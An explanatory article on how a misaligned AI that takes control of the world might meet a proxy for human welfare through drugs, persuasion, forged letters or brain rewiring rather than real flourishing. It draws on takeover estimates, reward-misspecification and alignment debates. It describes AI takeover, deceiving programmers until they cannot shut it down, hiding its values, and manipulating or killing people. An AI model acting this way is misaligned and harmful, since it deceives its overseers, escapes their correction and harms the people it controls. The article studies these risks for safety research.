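# Manufactured contentment: how a misaligned AI that cared about human welfare might satisfy that concern without human flourishing

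## The scenario, and three things that can be called welfare

Manufactured contentment is satisfaction or calm that comes from acting on a person, or on whatever measures how the person is doing, without making the person's life any better. It comes up in AI safety because of a possible future in which a powerful, misaligned AI takes control of the world. A misaligned AI has different aims from the ones its developers intended. This one still lets people live and has some concern for how they fare. A custodian AI is any AI that holds power over humanity and keeps people alive, for whatever reason.

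An AI cares about something, in the sense used here, if its choices tend to bring that thing about and it will give up at least a little of something else to get it. This doesn't require warmth. People who hope that a custodian would look after human welfare usually have flourishing in mind, meaning a life that goes well in the full sense. On many views, that includes truth, freedom, relationships and achievement as well as good feeling. The custodian might instead care about a proxy, a measurable stand-in that is close to flourishing but far easier to supply, such as high satisfaction scores or an absence of distress. With enough power, it could maximize the proxy while people's lives stayed the same or got worse.

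### Whether anyone would be left

The scenario is conditional, and many who discuss AI takeover expect no survivors. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called their 2025 book on the subject *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* of it (2025) puts the institute's probability of AI wiping out humanity at around 95 to 99 per cent, though he adds that its staff are cagey about the figure. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares describe several ways an AI might care slightly about people, but write that they don't expect events even to begin going that way.

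Ryan Greenblatt thinks survival is more likely in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, written for the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. He agrees that an AI with no motive to keep people alive would kill everyone, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion. But he estimates that sparing people would probably delay that expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources the AIs would eventually command, so even a very weak motive could be enough. He puts the chance that some such motive would exist at perhaps 85 per cent. Overall, he guesses that a takeover would cause extinction about a quarter of the time, and that the expected death toll would be about half of the people now living. These numbers are rough, and he calls the topic very speculative.

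Survival on such terms could be grim. Greenblatt notes that an AI with only a faint motive to keep people alive might still boil the oceans while it kept them in a shelter. He also counts as a death any change made without consent that turns someone into an extremely different person, even if the body lives on. His example, which he thinks unlikely, is an AI that rewires everyone's brain to approve of it. He would therefore count as deaths some outcomes that could pass for a custodian's success. A commenter under the post thought that if a victorious AI did end up with some goal about humans, the result 99 times in 100 (an admittedly made-up number) would be crude simulated humans who praise it constantly.

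AI 2027, a 2025 scenario that follows a fictional AI company month by month, has a similar ending. The AIs kill humanity with biological weapons. They then keep bioengineered human-like creatures, related to people roughly as corgis are to wolves, in office-like rooms where they sit "excitedly approving of everything", since that satisfies some of the AIs' drives. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* gives more weight to a milder outcome, in which AIs endorse human welfare at least slightly and people go on living without power. The AIs' idea of welfare matters most in this outcome, because people are still alive to be affected by it.

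### Why the concern might fix on a proxy

Developers instill values in a modern AI through training rather than writing them in line by line. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes OpenAI's procedure for ChatGPT. The company has the model write several responses to a prompt and scores them with reward signals for whether they are correct, helpful and safe and whether users like them. It then adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Each signal has to be something a computer can log, and it is much harder to log whether the user's life went better over the following year.

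In April 2025 OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals it used to train a model update. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after release. The company thinks several changes combined to cause the behaviour, and that the ratings probably amplified it.

In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, another page of their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares argue more generally that training data fit two targets equally well. One is doing what is genuinely helpful, which the developers intended, and the other is doing what makes the human call it helpful. A companion page, *Why would an AI steer toward anything*, gives a simpler example. An AI that has been trained to paint a barn red may have come to like red barns, smooth arm movements, bright colours, or approving looks from the owner, since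 each of these drives gets the barn painted in training.

They also think that simple drives tend to arise more easily. A squirrel hoards nuts because it wants to hoard nuts, without planning for winter. That urge could evolve long before a brain that understands what winter is. Similarly, they think training reinforces whatever mechanism most easily produces better-scoring behaviour, and an impulse to please may be easier to learn than an understanding of what is good for someone.

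Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris put the argument more carefully in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025). A motive gains influence over an AI to the extent that it leads to behaviour that training reinforces. So a motive aimed at something merely correlated with reinforcement, such as wanting developers to say good things about the AI, can gain a lot of influence. Wherever the scoring is flawed, the motive the developers intended is reinforced slightly less, because an AI with that motive doesn't exploit the flaw for extra points. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, describes AIs that pursue a collection of such correlates for their own sake, including saying sycophantic things to the user.

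But Mallen and Shlegeris don't conclude that an AI must end up pursuing the proxy. Training rarely pushes a model all the way to the best-scoring behaviour. Much of what current models do still reflects their earlier training on human text, and developers may make the intended motive so salient that the AI picks it up anyway. Developers also test models on measures they held back from training, and retrain those that do poorly. AI 2027 concedes that there is no consensus about what goals advanced AIs will have. The argument does establish that good behaviour under training is weak evidence about which target an AI has taken on, since both targets produce it.

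If the target is the proxy, Goodhart's law applies. Informally, this law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is that a measure tends to stop tracking what it was meant to measure once somebody makes it a target. Yudkowsky and Soares use the human taste for sugar as an example. Sweetness was a decent guide to nourishment as long as the sweet things within reach were nourishing. Then people learned to manufacture sweetness, and the tastiest foods became some of the least healthy. People's tastes and bodily needs stayed the same while their options changed, and a custodian AI would have more options than anyone has ever had. The informal law is enough to show the danger, but how far the measure and the goal diverge depends on assumptions that mathematicians can state exactly.

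### The record, the feeling and the life

Suppose Marta, a retired bus driver, lives under a custodian AI. Every evening she rates her satisfaction from 0 to 10 on a screen in her kitchen. The record is that number and anything else the custodian can log about her, such as her tone of voice, her stress hormones or whether she complains. The feeling is what the evening is like for her. Her life is her actual situation, including whether she is healthy and free to leave, whether her friends are really her friends, and whether her beliefs about her family are true.

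The record can be good even when the person feels bad. Marta has noticed that any score below seven brings a visit from a machine that frightens her, so she taps nine and dreads tomorrow's question. Alexander retells a blunter example from Yudkowsky and Soares's book, in which a chatbot called Mink, trained to maximise user engagement, becomes superintelligent, puts people in cages and forces them to chat all day and express constant delight. Yudkowsky and Soares call this a stupid toy example, far too simple to come true, but it does show that a record of delight can exist with little or no delight behind it.

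A person can also feel good while her life is going badly. Suppose nothing frightens Marta and her nine is sincere. Her son emigrated some years ago and died two winters back. She doesn't know, because the custodian writes weekly letters in his name, and they are the best part of her week. A more sensitive instrument in the kitchen wouldn't detect the problem, because her happiness is real.

Now suppose the son is alive and visits on Sundays, and he and Marta argue about her garden. She taps six, which is her honest answer. A custodian that judged by scores, or even by feelings, would prefer the case with the forged letters.

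### What the theories of wellbeing count

Philosophers use "wellbeing" to mean what is ultimately good for a person, rather than what is useful for getting something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sorts theories of it into three families, a division that Derek Parfit set out in 1984 and that is now standard.

Hedonists hold that wellbeing is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) notes that most hedonists count nausea, itching and depression as pain. The view is attractive because it is hard to see how anything could be good for Marta if she never enjoyed it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* classes hedonism as a "mental state" theory, on which nothing can be good or bad for a person unless it affects her consciousness. On such a theory, winning a Nobel Prize improves a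 life only through effects such as the pleasure it brings. The forged letters therefore do Marta no harm while she is deceived. Many philosophers reject hedonism because of cases like this, above all Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imagined device that supplies any experience one likes, none of it real. Even so, a hedonist needn't approve of every drug, since a custodian that kept Marta half asleep would remove her pain without giving her any pleasure. Faint pleasure that lasts a very long time is a harder case. Jeremy Bentham measured pleasures by their duration and intensity, and by that measure the mild contentment of an oyster, if it lasted long enough, would be better than eighty fulfilling human years. John Stuart Mill tried to avoid this result by ranking some pleasures higher in quality, but his critics say that in doing so he stopped being a hedonist.

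Desire theorists say that a person's life goes well to the extent that she actually gets what she wants, not merely believes she has it. Marta wants to hear from her son and doesn't, so on this view the forged letters leave her badly off, whatever she believes. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini support the theory with Fred Feldman's fictional Stoicus, who wants only peace and quiet, gets it without a single episode of sensory pleasure, and dies happy. From outside he might look like a man under sedation, but he wanted this life and got it. Desire theorists therefore judge welfare by the person's life, or at least by the parts of it she has wishes about. The theory's weak point is where those wishes come from. Parfit imagined a free and plentiful drug that gives no pleasure but causes a fierce craving every morning, with severe suffering for anyone who goes without. An addict satisfies one more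 strong desire each day and seems no better off for it. Some desire theorists respond by giving priority to desires about the shape of one's whole life, others by looking to what a person would want if fully informed. A custodian with influence over Marta's wishes could still do a lot of damage. If it brought her to want nothing beyond pleasant evenings, the forged letters would give her everything she wanted.

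Objective list theorists hold that some things are good for people whether or not they add pleasure or satisfy a desire. The list usually includes knowledge, friendship and achievement, and some philosophers add autonomy. Pleasure can be on it too, but most entries concern a person's life rather than how she feels about it. Marta's letters fail on several of these counts, because she is wrong about something that matters to her and the relationship she treasures has no other person in it. Critics find the approach élitist, because it lets a philosopher tell a contented woman that her life is poor. Some defenders have adopted a hybrid view, on which the listed goods benefit a person only when she also enjoys or wants them. A custodian would find that version especially hard to counterfeit, since it requires both the good itself and the person's enjoyment of it or desire for it. The Stanford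 Encyclopedia of Philosophy admits that objective list theorists can defend their choice of goods only by appeal to reflective judgement, but points out that hedonists and desire theorists are in the same position.

None of these theories treats the record as valuable in itself. Researchers use it because feelings and lives are hard to measure. Psychologists who study happiness rely on self-reports and daily questionnaires, and economists took up desire theories partly because they can observe people's choices but not their pleasures. This is a sensible compromise in ordinary research, because the researcher can't remake the person filling in the questionnaire.

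### The means, and who expects them

A custodian would have that power, and could use it in four main ways. Sedation would dull Marta's distress, so she would stop complaining. Stimulation would produce pleasure or craving by acting directly on her brain's reward circuits, with electrodes or drugs. Manipulation would change what she wants and expects until a smaller life seemed enough to her. Illusion would leave her wants unchanged but give her false beliefs, as the letters do. If the custodian cared only about the record, it could also enter the nines itself, without involving Marta.

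Whether the AI would do any of this is disputed. Nick Bostrom and Yudkowsky made the early case that it would. Yudkowsky's version rests on edge instantiation, his hypothesis that the option scoring highest on a stated goal is usually a strange extreme of what is possible. Their critics answer that an AI clever enough to take over the world would know that drugged people are not thriving, and would act on that if it really cared about welfare. Some think that even a slightly concerned AI would care about what people themselves want and leave them a modest but decent future. Yudkowsky and Soares expect slight concern to produce something stranger than a drugged population. In *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, also from the supplement, they suggest that an AI with an urge to preserve humanity might keep the species but edit out traits it finds abhorrent, such as loneliness or music,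 much as people would like to keep the screwworm fly but stop its larvae from eating living flesh.

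## The case that a powerful custodian would manufacture contentment

The argument began as an objection to a plan for keeping people safe. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, distrusted fixed laws for robots because he pictured "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". His *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001) proposed giving AI emotions instead, above all an unconditional love for all humans. Engineers would first train a simple machine to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire what it had learned into a far more capable machine as its basic values, so that people's happiness would reinforce its behaviour and their unhappiness would discourage it. This is broadly similar to how companies now train chatbots.

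Yudkowsky replied on a mailing list in May 2003 that a euphoric drug would meet this goal, and so would quintillions of tiny mannequins. Hibbard (2003) answered that an intelligent mind would build a model of the world that linked happiness with a loving family, freedom, friends and meaningful work, and unhappiness with loneliness, hunger and drug addiction. He used himself as an example, saying that he is moved by the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, yet his model of the world never leads him to consider drugging her or replacing her with a doll and a tape recording. But Hibbard presumably cares about his wife for other reasons too. An AI that valued only the sound could have an equally accurate model of the world, and that model would include the tape recording as another way to produce the sound.

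The two men argued again in 2006, after Yudkowsky asked in a draft book chapter whether Hibbard's AI would tile the galaxy with molecular pictures of smiley faces. Hibbard (2006) objected that a superintelligence would recognise expressions better than any human and that such pictures wouldn't fool it. Yudkowsky (2006) replied that nobody would be fooling it. The code is the AI itself, not a set of instructions that the AI can review and reject if they seem wrong. While the AI was weak, it couldn't make molecular faces, so no trainer would have marked one as a mistake. By the time it could make them, a vast number of tiny smiles would outweigh a trainer's frowns.

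Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories* (2008) uses smiles to illustrate how training data can fit two targets equally well. A rule that counts molecular smiley faces as smiles and a rule that excludes them can both fit every labelled picture. There are 2^65,536 possible black-and-white images 256 pixels on a side, and every way of dividing them into smiles and non-smiles is a possible concept, so any realistic training set fits an astronomical number of concepts. Present-day models can tell a sculpture of a smile from a happy person, which somewhat weakens this argument, but it doesn't show that the reward shaping a model's values makes the same distinction.

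Yudkowsky adds that even a perfect concept of a smile wouldn't help. An AI with that concept would behave well as long as pleasing people was its only way to get smiles. Once it had its own nanotechnology, it would wire human faces into permanent smiles and start copying them.

By 2008 Hibbard had restated his AI's goal as people's "long-term life satisfaction", a much better target than smiles. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) dismissed the smiley-face objection as moot but accepted that his AI would maximise its reinforcement by modifying people to make them easier to satisfy. Such an AI would be manufacturing contentment, even though its target sounds close to flourishing.

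### Meeting a goal perversely

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the name "perverse instantiation" to cases where an AI fulfils its stated goal in a way that defeats the intention of the people who set it. John Danaher summarises Bostrom's examples for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. An AI with the goal of making people smile could paralyse their facial muscles into a permanent smile. If the programmers forbade direct interference with the muscles, it could stimulate the part of the brain that controls them. An AI with the goal of making people happy could implant electrodes in their pleasure centres and keep them on a "bliss loop".

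An AI this capable would presumably know that nobody meant any of this, and Bostrom agrees that it might. But its final goal is to make people happy, so what the programmers meant matters to it only as a means to that goal. Knowing their intentions could help it pretend to share them until they could no longer shut it down. A custodian that has already taken control wouldn't need to pretend. *Superintelligence 12*, Katja Grace's notes for a reading group on the book, also says that the AI knows what people meant, but its goal is the smile.

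Wolf-Brenner, in *Make Us Smile! AI and the Violation of Human Intentions*, finds the definition too vague. People use AI largely to find solutions they hadn't thought of, and nobody can intend a solution before knowing it. When DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, it played a move that it estimated a human had a one in 10,000 chance of choosing. Its programmers hadn't intended that move, but they were delighted with it. Wolf-Brenner blames most bad cases on badly stated goals, much as a vegetarian who asks only for a sandwich is at fault if it comes with ham.

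The definition can easily be repaired by counting a solution as perverse if the people who set the goal would reject it on seeing it. That test excludes AlphaGo's move but includes one of Wolf-Brenner's own examples, reducing maternal mortality by sterilising every man. Blaming the programmers also does little to help the people who have to live with the result, and a custodian may have picked up its concern in training without anyone stating it as a goal.

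### The pull toward extremes

Bostrom's examples show that perverse options exist, but not that an AI would pick one out of all the ways to make people smile. Yudkowsky's hypothesis in *Edge instantiation*, that the highest-scoring option is usually a strange extreme, gives a reason why it would. His main example is again Hibbard's smiles. If more smiles are better, the best plan makes as many as it can, so each one has to be tiny, and the tiniest smiles are nothing like the ones on human faces. The AI would shrink them without being told to, because nothing fixed their size and smaller smiles allow a higher count.

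Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made the general point in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). A system that optimises a function of n variables, when its objective depends on only k of them, will often set the remaining variables to extreme values, and one of those may be something people care about. If a custodian's objective depends only on Marta's evening score, the remaining variables include her freedom, the truth of her beliefs and the company she keeps. Yudkowsky similarly argues that an AI that made people as safe as possible would drive their freedom to zero.

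Designers can miss this without making any mistake about the options they consider. Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, sets out how. A designer thinks of several options and finds that one of them, A, scores best on the goal U. She also sees that A would be good by her own standard, V, and concludes that an AI maximising U would be a fine thing to build. But the AI searches more options than she did, and one of them is B:

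E[U | B] > E[U | A], while E[V | B] ≪ E[V | A].

B has a higher expected score on the goal but is far worse by her own standard. The entry gives a real example of this oversight. In 2009 the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber told a conference that an AI should maximise how much it improves at compressing its sensory data. He expected such an AI to pursue science and art. Yudkowsky suggested from the audience that it would instead build devices that encrypt long, regular strings of ones and zeros and then reveal the key.

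Russell's statement is a rule of thumb, and people have doubted how widely it holds. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* grants that it is probably true when an AI pushes the variables it cares about to values that never occur naturally, but suggests that it might not hold if plausible values are enough. *AGI is likely to be cautious* objects that extremes are likely only when the AI knows its environment perfectly, which no real AI does. Ignorance would restrain a custodian less than most AIs, since it could spend years testing a sedative on a few people before giving it to everyone.

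Another limit of the argument, which its supporters seldom mention, is that an optimizer changes a variable outside its objective only if doing so raises its score or frees resources that can. A custodian would have no reason to interfere with Marta's friendships if they used none of its resources and never made her less content.

### Settling for enough, and forbidding the worst

One natural remedy is an AI that satisfices, or stops at good enough, but such an AI could still keep working to make success more certain. Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI that scores 1 if a cauldron holds at least four buckets of water and 0 otherwise. Flooding the room can't raise its score above 1. But the AI can never be certain that the cauldron is full, so if building more machines to keep refilling it raises the probability from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent, that is the better plan. Bostrom makes the same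 point about an AI that has to produce a million paperclips and would keep producing them in case it had fallen short.

The designer could instead have the AI accept any plan with an expected score of at least 0.999. Four buckets would pass, but so would flooding the room, and some other part of the AI would have to choose between them. Yudkowsky worries that this part may itself be a maximiser, such as a search routine that minimises disk use. The easiest way for the AI to reach its threshold might even be to build a second AI that had no threshold.

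These are reasons to think that a threshold guarantees nothing, but they don't show that a satisficer would usually do something strange. One whose inner routines happened to favour familiar plans would fetch the four buckets. Danaher, after following Bostrom through much the same argument, admits that he doesn't know what to make of so many possibilities. Yudkowsky thinks that a goal covering everything people care about would avoid the problem, and that an AI that optimised only mildly at every stage of its reasoning might avoid it too, though nobody yet knew how to build one.

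Another remedy is to forbid the bad options by name. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* applies this to an AI that maximises human happiness. At first the AI tells jokes and helps landladies take out the rubbish. When it becomes clever enough to consider giving people heroin, the programmers penalise that, and it turns to cocaine. They penalise every drug on the prohibited list, so it plans research into a new one. They penalise forced drugging by the AI, so it considers building a separate machine to drug people, then paying humans to do it, then running an advertising campaign so that people take heroin voluntarily. After they penalise persuasion, it goes back to taking out the rubbish, and the problem seems solved. Later, when it is too capable for anyone to edit against its will, it notices that it could alter human brains to produce extreme levels of natural opiates.

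Each new plan resembles the last because whatever made the old plan score well also makes similar plans score well. This pattern depends on there being too many similar plans for anyone to list. In noughts and crosses, one could forbid the centre square and be sure that no other square plays the same role, but nobody can list every chemical or trick that works like heroin.

The argument also depends on the AI searching for whichever plan does best. A commenter on the entry, whom its author addresses as Paul, doubts that sensible people would build an AI to maximise something minus a list of exceptions, because the design "looks totally doomed". He expects workable systems not to maximise explicit goals at all. The author replies that even those systems would probably take the maximum of something somewhere in their workings, and they leave the disagreement unresolved. *Nearest unblocked strategy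 versus learning patches* considers an AI that learns from each prohibition instead of evading it. This could help a good deal while the programmers are still in charge, but after a takeover nobody would be adding prohibitions, and the custodian would have only the ones it had already learned.

### What would satisfy each proxy

Whether a custodian would manufacture contentment, and how, depends on its proxy. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) tests moral theories by imagining a Golem Genie, a hugely powerful being that enforces to the letter whatever principles people give it. The same exercise works for proxies. The table gives what looks like the easiest way to satisfy each proxy if the custodian cares about the average across whoever exists, if it cares about the total, and if it needs every person now alive to stay alive and meet the condition.

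| Proxy | Average | Total | Every person now alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported satisfaction | Write top scores into the log | Write as many top scores as the storage will hold | Write a top score beside each name, unless the reports must be sincere |
| Felt pleasure | Keep a few people who are easy to please, stimulate their brains and let the rest die | Run vast numbers of minimal digital minds, each in a loop of pleasure | Stimulate each person's reward circuits |
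| Absence of distress | Keep one person under sedation, or nobody if an empty world counts as zero | Leave nobody alive | Sedate everyone |
| Fulfilled wishes | Keep a few people with very modest wishes | Create vast numbers of minds that wish for something trivial and get it | Change each person's wishes until they are easy to grant |

Hibbard warned in 2001 that an AI maximising average happiness might learn to cause the deaths of unhappy people. Muehlhauser and Helm think an AI maximising pleasure might fill its surroundings with tiny digital minds, each repeating one supremely pleasant experience. Bostrom, quoted in Goodreads' *Superintelligence Quotes*, adds that for efficiency the AI would leave out every mental faculty that pleasure doesn't require. If only human pleasure counted, Muehlhauser and Helm suggest, the AI could rebuild people's brains so that lying still on the ground felt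 as good as anything can.

They also argue that one person's wishes often conflict with another's, and many people have wishes that contradict each other, so no arrangement of the world could grant them all. An AI that rewired everyone to want nothing except to lie on the ground could grant every wish. This works only if the AI counts the wishes people have after the change, because rewiring people does nothing to grant the wishes they have now.

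The row for reported satisfaction gives little reason to expect a drugged population. A custodian that cared only about the record would have no reason to drug Marta, since writing nines into the log is easier and never fails. Minimising distress may not lead to a drugged population either, because the surest way to have no distress is to have no people. Muehlhauser and Helm expect an AI that minimised human suffering to look for a painless way to kill everyone.

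Manufactured contentment is therefore the easiest way to satisfy a proxy only if the proxy requires living people to be in some inner state, such as calm, pleasure or sincere satisfaction, regardless of how they came to be in it. If the proxy required less, the custodian could do without the people or at least ignore how they feel. Drugs wouldn't satisfy a proxy that also covered people's real circumstances.

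Nobody has shown that training would give an AI a concern that falls inside the band. But assuming the AI is a custodian already rules out some concerns outside it, because a custodian by definition keeps people alive. An AI whose proxy could be satisfied without people would probably never have become a custodian, unless it had some other reason to spare them.

### An example with invented prices

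Suppose the custodian's proxy is a satisfaction score of at least nine from each living person. The custodian could meet this by entering the scores itself or by killing anyone who reports a lower one, so suppose also that the scores must be sincere and that everyone now alive must stay alive. The custodian treats the condition as met for a person who scores at least nine on at least 950 of every 1,000 evenings. All the figures below are invented.

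| Means | Price per person per year | Evenings in 1,000 with a sincere nine | Pleasure, on a scale with no top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better circumstances | 500 | 950 | 40 |
| Persuasion to expect less | 20 | 970 | 15 |
| Drugs | 5 | 999 | 90 |

All three means are adequate, but drugs require the fewest units. For eight billion people, they require 40 billion units a year, compared with 4 trillion for better circumstances. If the custodian's makers had forbidden drugs, persuasion would require the fewest, at 160 billion. Marta would come to believe that one visit a year from her son was more than she had a right to expect, and she would sincerely tap nine.

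Banning persuasion as well would leave better circumstances as the only option in the table. But the table doesn't list every option. Forged letters, for example, might take 30 units a year, and a custodian could think of them even if the people who wrote the prohibitions hadn't.

### Price and height

So far, the custodian in the example has chosen the easiest means that is good enough. This argument is often confused with a second one, in which the AI takes whatever scores highest, regardless of effort. Danaher uses the first to explain Bostrom's frozen smiles, since jokes are laborious and paralysis is more efficient. Yudkowsky's molecular smiley faces illustrate the second, because shrinking the faces raises the count. Muehlhauser and Helm use both, writing that rewiring people would probably yield more utility than building a utopia, and that simple wishes would be easier for the AI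 to fulfil.

The difference matters because flourishing might take almost none of a superintelligence's resources. On Greenblatt's estimate, sparing everyone would take only a tiny share of the AIs' resources, and good lives needn't take vastly more than bare survival. But if the resources needed for every option in the table fell by a factor of a million, a custodian that cared only about minimising resource use would still choose drugs, because they would still need the least.

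But the custodian's only reason to manufacture contentment is now a saving of 0.000495 units. If it valued a real improvement in a person's life at even 0.001 units, it would improve her circumstances instead. At the old prices, the same faint concern would not have changed its decision. Price is therefore a weak reason to expect a very rich custodian to manufacture contentment, unless flourishing requires things that wealth doesn't make easier to provide. Freedom may be one of them, since free people could try to take back control.

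An AI that maximises total welfare would have reason to save resources no matter how many it had. Whatever it used on Marta's garden could have run more digital minds, so a method that used fewer resources would let it reach a higher total. It would have little reason to keep Marta, though.

The argument from height doesn't depend on the resources each method requires. Even if no method required any, a custodian that maximised pleasure would still choose drugs, because they score 90 for pleasure and better circumstances score 40. If drugs were forbidden, it would choose better circumstances over persuasion, whereas it would choose persuasion if it were saving resources. An electrode that scored 300 would beat both.

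Putting a ceiling on the scale doesn't remove the problem. Suppose the custodian aims no higher than a nine but wants nines as reliably as possible. Better circumstances would produce a nine on 950 evenings in 1,000 and drugs would on 999, so it would choose drugs. Better circumstances fall short because a good life for Marta includes some Sundays when she argues with her son, and however much the custodian spent, it couldn't prevent those arguments while leaving them free to disagree.

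If providing flourishing takes almost no resources, the remaining argument is therefore that artificial means would score higher than a good life on the custodian's proxy for welfare. This is an assumption about human brains that is built into the invented figures. The argument also needs a custodian that maximises its proxy and is indifferent to how it does so. Richard Loosemore, a critic whom Danaher mentions, objects that the worry presupposes a particular style of AI that nobody has to build.

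## The case that an AI that understands welfare would not drug people

In 2012 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in the New Yorker that an all-powerful computer told to maximise human pleasure "might consign us all to an intravenous dopamine drip". He compared it to a genie that grants the wish people spoke rather than the one they meant. Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, replied that an AI clever enough to do this to everyone couldn't be so confused that it thought the plan benevolent. He set aside whether such a drip would make anybody happy.

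Loosemore says he isn't assuming that an AI would share human morals. His complaint is about consistency, and it runs roughly as follows.

1. The AI is so intelligent that nobody can stop it.
2. Its goal is to make people happy, and it concludes that the way to do this is to put everyone on a drip.
3. People object violently. The programmers tell the AI that a design error has led it to a plan they never intended, and it understands them.
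4. It also knows that its reasoning can go wrong. Abstract words like "happiness" have vague edges, its probabilities contain errors, and it has to cut its searches short, so a conclusion can depend on where it happened to stop.
5. It still treats its conclusion about the drip as beyond question. Loosemore calls this the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility.
6. Nothing coherent can accept that its reasoning is fallible while acting as if this piece of reasoning couldn't be. An AI with such a flaw would break down before it became powerful, or else notice the flaw and redesign itself.

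In the 2014 paper, Loosemore is confident that the redesigned AI would be safe. In a revised version, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, he says only that it would be less unstable and "(probably) safer".

He blames the scenario on one style of design, in which the AI stores its goal as a logical statement, scores every possible state of the world and looks for the highest score. He prefers a system in which many weak constraints act on one another until they reach a mutually consistent state. "Happiness" would then be connected to thousands of other ideas, including consent, and a plan that made people scream would conflict with most of them. When he wrote, nobody had built a general AI in either style, but he counted seven billion human brains as working examples of the one he preferred. Today's leading models are neural networks that hold their knowledge in diffuse patterns,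 which is closer to the design he preferred than to the one he attacked, but how a system stores knowledge doesn't determine what goals it will pursue.

### Knowing what people meant, and wanting it

The usual reply is Bostrom's point that an AI can know what its makers meant without having that as its goal. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made the same point in the title of an essay, "The genie knows, but doesn't care". In the online discussion *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, a critic of Loosemore adds that the AI would listen to the protests and correctly conclude that its programmers now regard its goal as a mistake.

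Suppose the custodian's goal is for Marta's brain to be in a certain chemical state. It can correctly believe that she hates the idea of the drip, that its makers would be horrified, and that they blundered when they gave it this goal. None of this contradicts its belief that the drip will produce that state. So the AI can be as humble about its reasoning as Loosemore wants and still put Marta on the drip. Another commenter suggests that "value infallibility" would be a better name for what bothers Loosemore, since an AI can doubt any of its beliefs without having any reason to think its goal mistaken.

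Loosemore answers that sticking to the literal goal despite all that evidence is exactly what he meant by the doctrine. But he concedes that some planning mechanisms "absolutely would" produce the crazy behaviour. He doesn't expect an AI with one of them to become dangerous, because it would behave incoherently throughout its development and never learn enough about the world to outsmart anyone. His argument is now a prediction about which designs work, rather than a charge of logical contradiction, and the prediction could be right or wrong.

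Loosemore and his critics are each right about a different kind of AI. If the goal is to bring about whatever the programmers mean by happiness, their horror at the drip is excellent evidence that it would fail, and a competent AI would abandon the plan. But if the goal is a chemical state, the AI can learn something about the programmers from their horror, but nothing about that state. Loosemore's argument therefore requires a goal that the AI has to interpret by asking what people meant, while his critics' argument requires an AI that can grow very capable even though its goal stays fixed whatever anyone meant. One participant in the discussion fairly complains that people keep presenting the fixed goal as a truth about all AIs when it depends on the architecture.

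A goal that refers to people's opinions can also go wrong. Yudkowsky had considered adding code that would make an AI check its plans with its programmers, and called it an extremely good idea. But he warned that an AI trying to maximise the programmers' satisfaction with its code might do best by rewiring their brains. Loosemore asks why the AI wouldn't first ask the programmers whether they minded. He suspects that Yudkowsky has tacitly assumed that efficiency overrides everything else, when a designer could easily give it a low priority.

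They are talking about different checks. If the AI needs approval before it acts, then it also needs approval to rewire the programmers, and Loosemore's question has no good answer. If the AI is scored on how satisfied the programmers are, altering them is another way to raise its score. A check works as long as it is a condition that plans have to meet, but it can fail badly when it is a quantity to increase.

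### Failing the earlier tests

Kaj Sotala had written in support of the institute's more pessimistic view before long online discussions with Loosemore changed his mind about part of it. His 2015 paper, *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses*, gives the clearest version of the prediction that a drip-building AI would fail early. In its scenario, programmers train an AI on increasingly open-ended tasks, from stacking blocks to writing a sonnet to discussing whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in the first line. Each task requires the AI to know a good deal about what the programmer has in mind. An AI that interpreted "make people happy" as a request for dopamine drips would be ignoring so much context that it would already have failed at an earlier task, perhaps by writing a sonnet when asked to move a block.

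Sotala accepts this and calls many of the standard thought experiments misleading. He adds that nobody could install a goal in an AI as a short English sentence anyway.

The argument works against an AI that misreads instructions, but an AI might understand them perfectly and follow them for reasons of its own. Sotala describes someone very high on the psychopathy spectrum who believed until rather late in life that people cried and showed anguish deliberately, to win sympathy. This person was socially successful, even charismatic, and discovered the truth only when a partner was weeping in their arms. Passing as normal hadn't required the right understanding, let alone the right values. A superintelligent AI would also work out the truth, but by then it might have settled on different values and use its better understanding to hide them.

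Sotala also suspects that many people behave decently because others hold them to account. An AI might similarly learn behavior that benefits it only while humans can correct it, which they couldn't do once it became their custodian. Another worry is that human values grow out of human needs. For example, people's liking for meat slows the spread of concern for animals, but an AI that never eats wouldn't have that motive. Sotala thinks these considerations make human values harder to learn than most concepts, but not hopelessly so. He once thought that even the brightest people, working with the utmost care, would very likely fail to solve the problem, but by 2015 he thought they would probably succeed.

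### Concepts that arrive early

Language models have since strengthened the objection. They learn from an enormous amount of human writing before developers train them for any particular task, so they pick up the human idea of welfare long before they could overpower anyone. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-4 already gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and generally did what users intended, even when their wording didn't fully express it. He concluded that writing down which outcomes are good and which are bad, in a form engineers can use, was easier than the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had suggested.

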